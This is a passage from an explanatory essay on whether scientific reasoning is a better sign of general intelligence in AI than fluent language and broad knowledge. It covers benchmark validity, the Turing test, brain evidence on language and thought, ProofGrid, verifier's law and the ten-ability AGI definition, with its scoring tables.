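# Is scientific reasoning a better sign of general intelligence than fluent language and broad knowledge?

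## What the question asks and how a sign of intelligence can be tested

General intelligence is ability that applies to many kinds of task. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have it too. A machine that has it at about the human level or above is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so researchers look for signposts, which are observable performances they take as evidence that a system has it or is close to it. They disagree about which performances should count as signposts.

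The systems in dispute are mostly language models. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). They then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. Much of the text comes from the internet, where people argue, calculate and recall facts. A model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at reproducing the results of those activities. Its correct answers are therefore hard to interpret, because it may have worked through the problem or absorbed many similar pages.

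To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A high score on a benchmark shows directly that a model can do the task, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

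### Three candidate signposts

The oldest candidate is linguistic fluency, the ability to produce and understand well-formed, apt language. Alan Turing proposed a test of it in 1950, in which a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Machines can now pass this test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to adopt a persona and did much worse without them. A persona adds little knowledge or reasoning power, so passing seems to depend strongly on conversational style.

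Wide-ranging exams such as the benchmark MMLU usually test broad knowledge, the command of facts across many fields. Whoever scores such an exam has to decide how much each field should count. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average over all questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although there is no prior reason to think law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

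Scientific reasoning means deriving, proposing and testing claims by the methods of mathematics and the sciences. Its two parts are deduction, which is working out what follows from given premises, and discovery, which is finding new premises worth reasoning from. A machine could be excellent at deduction and poor at discovery. Kepler made a discovery when he proposed that planets move in ellipses, while an astronomer who uses his laws to calculate where Mars will be next month makes a deduction.

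Part of the appeal of scientific reasoning is that its results are verifiable, meaning that someone can check them without relying on how persuasive the answer sounds. The word covers three rather different checks:

- **Machine-checked proof.** A program such as Lean goes through a formal proof step by step and confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. The check is extremely strict, but it leaves open whether the theorem matters or whether the definitions capture what the mathematician meant.
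- **Known answer.** A grader compares the response with an answer key. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. It works as well for the date of a battle as for a problem in physics, so it does nothing to set science apart from broad knowledge. Someone must also have the answer already, which rules out most tests of real discovery.
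- **Experiment.** Researchers make a prediction and see whether it comes true. Only this check can test a new claim about nature, but it is slow and noisy, and a failure may lie in the apparatus.

### What "general intelligence" can mean

In psychology, general intelligence is a pattern in test scores. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises this tendency, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Below *g*, psychologists place broad abilities. The two most relevant here are fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems without relying on learned content, and crystallised knowledge, which is the knowledge and verbal skill a person builds up by learning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that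 general intelligence describes correlations between abilities and cannot be measured by counting them. It also separates *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes the regularity, which is disputed. On either view, the correlations exist only across a population, so a single machine can't be tested for them, but it can be placed on a dimension defined by many machines' scores.

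Many AI researchers mean breadth of competence instead. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known version in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A more recent proposal defines AGI by ten abilities of a well-educated adult. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to drop the idea of a hidden trait altogether and measure generality directly. If $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over tasks, they define generality as

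$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

which is the model's average score on tasks drawn from $Q$. A great deal then hangs on $Q$, since a distribution full of laboratory problems and one full of office work can rank the same two models differently. Dhar and colleagues also warn that an average can conceal a difference in kind: of two models with equal averages, one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore want to know how success falls off as tasks get harder, as well as the average.

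François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what the system already knew and how much practice it had. He rejects performance as the measure because developers with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any particular task, which hides how well it copes with tasks that nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize, which runs contests on those puzzles, follows him in defining AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". Legg and Hutter, by contrast, call adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong" in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

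People usually apply all three meanings with humans as the model of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. On their account, humans are specialists in what evolution required of them, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these. They are probably right that human generality is relative, but we can still ask whether a machine's abilities are as broad as a person's,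 which is what most people who use the term AGI want to know.

Whether scientific reasoning is the better sign depends partly on what general intelligence means. If it means the tendency of test scores to rise together, one demanding test can in principle stand for all the rest, provided its scores follow the general factor closely. Scientific reasoning might be that test, but so might vocabulary. If general intelligence means breadth, no single field can stand for the whole, and a machine that proves theorems but cannot plan a journey falls short by definition. On Chollet's definition, how a system reaches a result matters as much as the result, so a proof found after modest preparation counts for more than the same proof found after training on thousands of similar ones. Discovery is a comparatively good sign on this definition, because nobody could have put the answer in the training data.

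Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how the choice of definition affects the verdict on the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological testing or learning efficiency, and was undecided under one based on economic value. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the systems have improved a good deal since. Better systems may change some of the verdicts, but their performance cannot settle which definition to use.

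### What a signpost has to do

A sign can support a conclusion in several ways, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. A sign of general intelligence is sufficient if everything that shows it has general intelligence, and necessary if everything with general intelligence shows it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing regarded doing well on his test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because an intelligent machine might do badly. Doing research-level science can't be necessary either, at least if humans are the standard, because most people have general intelligence but have never proved a new theorem.

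Sufficiency is the more tempting claim. The philosopher Keith Gunderson attacked it in 1964 by comparing Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. He thought success at one game was only one example of what intelligent beings can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that Turing's game is not narrow, because a long conversation with a skilled judge calls on memory, arithmetic, politics, the rules of games and much else. Someone who treats scientific reasoning as sufficient needs a similar reply. It is easier to give for a whole research project, which includes reading, planning and choosing a problem, than for proving a statement someone else supplied.

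A performance can also be a weaker kind of sign, either an early warning or a correlate. An early warning reliably appears some time before general ability does, which only a record over time can establish. A correlate rises and falls with general ability for whatever reason, perhaps because newer models are better at almost everything. Most evidence about AI supports a conclusion only to some degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even Turing's test is best understood as giving probabilistic support, which grows with the number of trials and the skill of the judges.

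Psychologists assess such evidence in terms of validity, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish several kinds. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast some later outcome that matters. They note that an employer does not care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. A test has construct validity if it measures the hidden attribute it claims to measure. This is harder to establish because no single outcome is enough, so investigators look for a pattern. Kearns gives the example that if the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores on geography trivia, they are evidence only of being good at benchmarks, not of a distinctly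 mathematical ability. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

People can eventually come to trust a new measure over the judgement they first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of thermometers, which were first trusted because the mercury roughly agreed with what felt hot. People later trusted the mercury over the feeling because its readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained them. Scientific reasoning might likewise become a better standard than today's loose impressions of intelligence, but it would need to give similarly regular results, and a theory would need to explain them.

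To be a better sign, scientific reasoning would also need incremental validity, which means adding information beyond what rival or easier-to-obtain signs already give. Hunsley and Meyer (2003) trace the requirement to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who wanted a clinical test to improve on a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. The requirement is hard to meet for AI because models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks, four of them built to resemble paid professional work. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single general index and once with a three-dimensional summary. The three-dimensional summary reduced the squared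 error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores' total variance is 1. This gain was real but small, and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based methods instead of linear ones. The work benchmarks also did not form a separate group in the correlations. A science benchmark must likewise provide information about a model that its knowledge scores, fluency and even release date do not.

### The child and the calculator

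Evidence that a skill indicates general intelligence in people does not necessarily apply to machines. Children who are good at arithmetic, for example, usually have other abilities too. A nine-year-old who multiplies large numbers quickly and correctly probably has a good memory, can concentrate and follow instructions, and will tend to do well in other school subjects. A pocket calculator gets the same answers faster than any child but can do almost nothing else.

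Sühr and colleagues make the point with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. They argue that human tests are instruments that psychologists calibrate on a particular population, and that nobody should carry the interpretation to a new one without checking for measurement invariance. If $X$ is a test score, $\xi$ the underlying trait and $g$ the group that a test-taker belongs to, invariance requires

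$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same amount of the trait must have the same chances of each score, whatever group they come from. Arithmetic plainly fails this as a measure of general ability across children and calculators, since the calculator gets top marks with next to no general ability.

Language models are much less narrow than calculators, so their case is less clear. They still differ from a human population in ways that affect the statistics. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, that the set of models changes far faster than human abilities do, and that a model's size strongly influences its score on most tasks. Krakauer adds that laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that ordinary psychological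 testing doesn't have.

A machine's score still has some value. Psychologists distinguish between using a test as a *sample* of the behaviour that interests them and using it as a *sign* of something else. A calculator's correct product is a good sample of multiplication, and a machine's valid proof is a good sample of proving theorems. To learn whether the proof is also a sign of wider ability, researchers have to see what else such machines can do.

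## The argument for judging by scientific reasoning

People who want to judge machines by scientific reasoning start from doubts about the other signposts. A machine can talk well and know a great deal, they think, without much general ability behind it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fluent language and factual recall no longer separate strong systems from weak ones.
2. Other people can check a scientific answer, so a system cannot earn credit by bluffing.
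3. A system cannot look up a new result, because nobody has written it down yet.
4. Research combines knowledge, planning, experiment and self-correction, so a system that can do research must have many abilities.

They conclude that success in science is better evidence of general intelligence than fluency or knowledge. Only the premise about research connects science with generality. The other premises are reasons to think that a success is genuine, but a genuine success can still be narrow, as when a calculator multiplies two numbers correctly.

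### The scientist as a model of general intelligence

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory made a strong version of the claim in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (December 2025). They call scientific general intelligence "a critical leap toward AGI" and a "definitive testbed" for advanced reasoning, planning and knowledge creation. They define it as an AI that can carry out the whole repeating cycle of scientific inquiry on its own, with the versatility and proficiency of a human scientist.

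The researchers took the cycle's four stages from an existing theory, the Practical Inquiry Model. Suppose a chemist wants to make a longer-lasting battery. She first reads what others have found about why batteries decay and decides which findings to trust (deliberation). She then proposes that a certain additive would slow the decay (conception). She builds and runs cells with and without the additive, or simulates them on a computer (action). Finally, she works out whether the additive or something else, such as a warm laboratory, made the difference (perception). She then uses what she learned to form a better question and returns to the literature.

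On this view, knowledge exams test only a small part of science. The Shanghai researchers place MMLU mainly under deliberation, and they think even much harder exams treat inquiry as a set of separate questions with fixed answers. On their own benchmark, the best system of late 2025 scored only about 30 out of 100. However, "general" in their definition covers only ten scientific fields and every stage of research, not everyday tasks such as comforting a friend or running a shop. They offer little argument that a system with general scientific ability would also be capable of such tasks.

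Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, including how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist could prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments, which would require autonomy, motives and the ability to learn cause and effect. It would also have to balance exploring against acting on what it already knows, just as a plant breeder must decide how many seasons to spend on new crosses before planting the best one found so far.

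Bennett's standard is much harder to meet than excellence in a single science. He points out that search programs, which try out possible solutions within fixed rules, can prove theorems, and that one beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. His ordering also leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Under this ordering, a machine that proves harder theorems than any scientist but cannot run an experiment is neither more nor less adaptable than the scientist, because each can do something the other cannot. Bennett and the Shanghai researchers therefore both support judging a machine by everything a working scientist does, not just by how well it solves hard scientific problems.

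### Fluency without thought

The case against fluency draws on the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) also tested two weaker systems in the same five-minute conversations. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has vastly more knowledge, 21% of the time. Since GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, the test does not rank machines by knowledge or reasoning ability.

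Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a model is. Judges could ask harder questions, but answering them too well can also reveal that a respondent is a machine.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, think people overrate fluent machines because they are used to inferring thought from fluency. That inference works well with other people, and until recently only people produced long stretches of coherent text. The paper distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use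 language to get things done in the world, and it draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time nearly human in formal competence and patchy in functional competence. Models have improved greatly since, but the distinction does not depend on how capable those earlier models were.

The argument rests on evidence about the brain, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) set out in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems and reason about logic, causes and scientific questions. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Similarly, in brain scans of healthy adults, the areas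 that respond strongly to sentences hardly respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, added a test of logic. For induction, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to guess the rule and apply it to new lists. For deduction, they judged arguments about things like coloured blocks. If large blocks are never yellow, it is easy to conclude that a large block is not yellow, but harder to conclude that a yellow block is not large. The two arguments have almost the same wording, so extra brain activity during the harder one should come from reasoning rather than reading. The language areas showed little or no extra activity in either task. Kean and colleagues also tested two people with extensive damage to these areas. Both scored no better than chance on sentence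 comprehension, but they solved 25 and 26 of 30 puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) studied 60 people who had had strokes in the left half of the brain. When asked to arrange pictures into a story, the 37 with aphasia earned 35% of the available points on average, and the other 23 earned 61%. After adjusting for age, education and the size of the injury, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on a task that involved less reasoning. They also describe "Chelsea", a woman born with a hearing loss who first encountered language at 32. She did well on many visual tasks but poorly on those that called for reasoning.

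Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one stroke can easily damage both. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of each injury, but injuries of the same size can reach different neighbouring areas. The group averages may still show that language helps people to reason, but a few adults who reason normally with almost no language are enough to refute the claim that adults need it. It is less clear whether children need language to learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues note that deaf children who grow up with little language can still learn mathematics and follow chains of causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. Kean and colleagues say that their results do not cover learning.

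The brain evidence shows that fluency and reasoning are different abilities, but all of it comes from people, so it cannot show how separate the two are in a language model. Language models learn both from the same text. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people convey much of their knowledge and common sense through language, so a machine can learn these things from language too.

### Whether language is the source of generality

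Some philosophers think language matters more than this argument implies. Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems trained extensively on language show strong domain-general reasoning, which means combining information about different subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's motives, in a single inference. Systems for recognising faces or playing board games may be superb at one task, but none can learn a new video game as fast as a person can.

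Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which record things like the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall. A machine predicting what happens next faces far fewer possibilities in words than in images, so the problem becomes small enough to solve. Rothschild says the claim would be proved wrong if, for example, a video system with no training on language continued scenes in ways that showed a grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims.

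If Rothschild is right, some celebrated successes in science are poor signs of general intelligence. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had failed to solve for decades, but it cannot plan an experiment or explain its predictions. A scientific achievement alone therefore does not guarantee breadth, and the ability to talk sensibly about almost anything is better evidence of it.

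This does not make fluency a good sign of general intelligence, though. Rothschild himself imagines a "fluent idiot", a machine whose sentences are grammatical and roughly on topic but otherwise make little sense. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it might reply that birds build nests in many states. Such a machine would have mastered language without being able to reason. Rothschild credits current models with reasoning because their answers are good across many subjects, which is evidence of breadth rather than fluency. Even if training on language is necessary for general reasoning, nearly all current models have had it, so we can't use it to tell which of them reason best.

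Science also depends on language because scientists read, write and argue. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) attributes human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which written language makes possible. Chimpanzees and crows make tools and improve them by trial and error, but there is no evidence that any animal tests general principles as scientists do. A machine's score in science may therefore partly reflect its language ability. The leading models no longer differ much in how well they read and write, so this is not a serious problem when comparing them.

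Written tests also leave out some of what scientists do. Pothos and Widdows observe that by the 1600s "scientific works" had come to mean publications. Teachers passed on Robert Hooke's mechanics and Gottfried Leibniz's calculus as science, but not Hooke's gear-cutting machines or Leibniz's mine pumps. A language model taking a written physics exam benefits from the same convention, because the exam doesn't test whether it can make the apparatus work.

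### Tests that bunch models together

Many older tests no longer separate models, but the reason has little to do with fluency or factual recall. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish two kinds of test saturation. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score around 95% or more, but the test may still rank the rest. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and their scores no longer distinguish them.

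Arkoudas and Batzoglou built ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and repair proofs in a very simple formal language. The problems involve no subject knowledge, and a program checks every step. The table compares one of its proof-writing tasks with MATH 500, a mathematics benchmark that grades final answers.

| Model | MATH 500 | ProofGrid proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
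| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models are within four points of each other on MATH 500 but 59 points apart on ProofGrid. MATH 500 also tests mathematical reasoning, so reasoning tests eventually stop separating models, just as knowledge tests do. ProofGrid separated these models because its task is harder and its check is stricter. A history exam that was obscure enough might also spread them out. These models are also well behind those of late 2026, and ProofGrid too will stop separating models once most of them do well on it.

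### How much a check rules out

ProofGrid also shows that "a checkable answer cannot be bluffed" is true of only some checks. When a grader checks only the final answer, a model can get full marks with a bad argument. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, but it consistently came in the bottom half of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested on ProofGrid. A model can also take a legitimate short cut by recalling a theorem. For example, it can answer a question about colouring at once if it recalls that a network containing a loop of odd length can't be coloured with two colours. Recalling the theorem is useful, but it reveals little about how the model would reason without it.

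A model cannot pass off an invalid proof as valid when a machine checks it, because one bad step makes the proof fail. But a valid proof does not show that the model has a stable grasp of logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make errors in their proofs that they correctly reject when shown the same step on its own. A person who did this might just be careless, but in a machine it suggests that researchers should be cautious about inferring a general skill in logic from success at one form of it.

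### What a new result reveals

A new theorem seems to avoid the problem of memorised answers altogether. Deduction can add to what people know, even though the premises already contain the conclusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use Fermat's last theorem to answer the objection that deduction never produces anything new. The theorem followed logically from the axioms of mathematics all along, but nobody knew whether it was true until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. His proof also connected the theorem with distant parts of mathematics and introduced powerful new techniques.

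It is harder to conclude from a new result that the system that found it has general ability. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei discusses Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and improves on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. Wei describes the method as an extremely clever form of guess-and-check, and remarks that it can amount to fitting a system to a single problem. Ordinarily that would be cheating, because a test should contain questions that the system did not practise on. It is acceptable in research because people want the solution and do not care whether the system could solve anything else.

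A system that produces a new result therefore cannot have copied the answer, but it may have found it through a vast search that works for only one problem, so interpreting the result also requires knowing how the system reached it. The result is stronger evidence of general intelligence if the same system has solved several unrelated kinds of problems without special preparation.

### Practice on checkable tasks

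Checkability has another drawback as a basis for judging machines, because developers can use the same checks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training goes best when:

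- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked, and not only marked right or wrong.

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. If so, a high score in mathematics may reflect how easily developers could train for it more than it reflects the model's other abilities. Similarly, when a pupil has spent a year on past papers, the marks are real but are a weaker guide to how the pupil will do in other subjects.

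Wei generalises the law from the history of AI and does not measure it. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The mechanism he describes is still plausible, and it is a good reason to discount success on easy-to-verify tasks somewhat.

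Defenders of scientific reasoning can answer that a skill gained through practice is still real. Human mathematicians also practise for years, and people don't value their theorems less for it. Training experiments can test whether practice on checkable problems also improves a model's other abilities, which is what matters for judging general intelligence.

### Proof, judgement and the whole of research

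Many parts of science are hard to check. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people in general. It is even harder to check whether a scientist has chosen a worthwhile question, because experts often disagree and may change their minds decades later.

Scientific reasoning is attractive as a sign of general intelligence because its results can be checked and because it draws on many abilities, but these two advantages mostly belong to different scientific tasks. The strictest check applies to proving a statement that someone else has supplied, which involves only a small part of the research cycle. A full research project requires far more abilities, but much of its quality is a matter of judgement, and a confident, well-written report can mislead the judges.

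The brain evidence is another reason not to treat success at proof as success at science. Kean and colleagues found that induction engaged a network that people use for many demanding tasks, while deduction drew on areas outside both that network and the language areas. Their induction task, guessing a rule from a few lists of numbers, involved only a very small discovery, and human brains are an uncertain guide to machines. But if finding a rule and working out its consequences rely on partly different resources even in people, we shouldn't assume that a machine that excels at one will excel at the other. Experiments can test a machine's discoveries directly, though it would still take years to learn whether a diet it proposed worked.

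## The argument for judging by broad competence

On the rival view, general intelligence is the ability to do many different things, so a test for it should cover many kinds of task. Scientific reasoning would be only one of them. AI researchers have long described their goal in these terms. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and tell jokes. These are ordinary abilities in a person, but a single machine that had them all would be remarkable because the tasks have so little in common.

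Supporters of judging by broad competence argue that a system that excels in one field and fails in most others is not general, however hard the field is. They add that researchers have treated difficult tasks as signs of intelligence before, and that machines then mastered those tasks without becoming able to do much else.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores and which most major intelligence tests now follow. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The table lists each ability with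 an example test and the points, out of ten, that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
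| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
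| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write new examples and grade a system's answers, so a company can't simply train its model on the test, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues also divide each ability into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points: two for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten, losing two for induction and the one for adaptation.

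GPT-5's profile was very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers hide such gaps with "capability contortions", in which one ability stands in for another. For instance, a programmer may give a model an entire codebase to read at once because it can't remember the code from yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. Both models are now well behind the best, and the project's page lists no later ones, so the totals are a better guide to how the measure works than to what current systems can do.

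In this scheme, science accounts for only two of the ten points for general knowledge, and a typical question is what net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity (zero). Induction is the tested ability closest to scientific discovery, but a system can score 100% without designing an experiment or choosing a research question.

Now imagine a specialist that is perfect at mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning and useless at everything else. Its score is

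$$\frac{2 \times 100 + 8 \times 0}{10} = 20\%.$$

GPT-4 scored higher, at 27%, although it earned only 4 of the 20 points available for those two abilities. A system with perfect general knowledge, perfect reading and writing, and no other ability would also score 20%. On this measure, strong reasoning therefore counts as much as fluency and knowledge together, and neither pair alone is enough for a high score.

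No real system is likely to resemble the specialist closely. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another. For example, working out what a shopper knows about a can of mouldy crisps takes some knowledge of cans and shops as well as reasoning. A system with full marks for reasoning would therefore probably score some points for other abilities, though we can't tell how many from the definition.

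### Weights, categories and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the equal weights are a choice, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. If mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted for 30% each, and the other eight abilities for 5% each, the specialist would score 60%, far ahead of GPT-4 at about 24% but still behind GPT-5 at 71%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. That is reasonable if we want to measure breadth, but it means that the specialist's low score under equal weights is not independent evidence that breadth is what matters.

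The categories are also open to question because they come from patterns in human scores. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) ask why humans should be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they would do badly on a spelling test. A blind mathematician would lose most of the ten-ability test's points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she was less generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test has to start from them. This is a fair reason to use the list of human abilities as a first draft, but it doesn't show that a machine needs every ability on the list to be generally intelligent.

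A further problem is that an average lets strengths make up for gaps. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of stricter averages:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more, and at $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. The table adds the imaginary specialist to Fourati's figures, which are based on a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.

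| System | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | Average over $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 24% |
| Specialist | 20% | 4% | 0% | about 3% |

These numbers are less exact than they look. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero should make the geometric mean zero. It gets 16% only because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and a different number would change the result. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its score of about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

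The objection to simple averages is still sound. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. A profile also avoids the argument about weights, but it doesn't give a single answer about which system is more general.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

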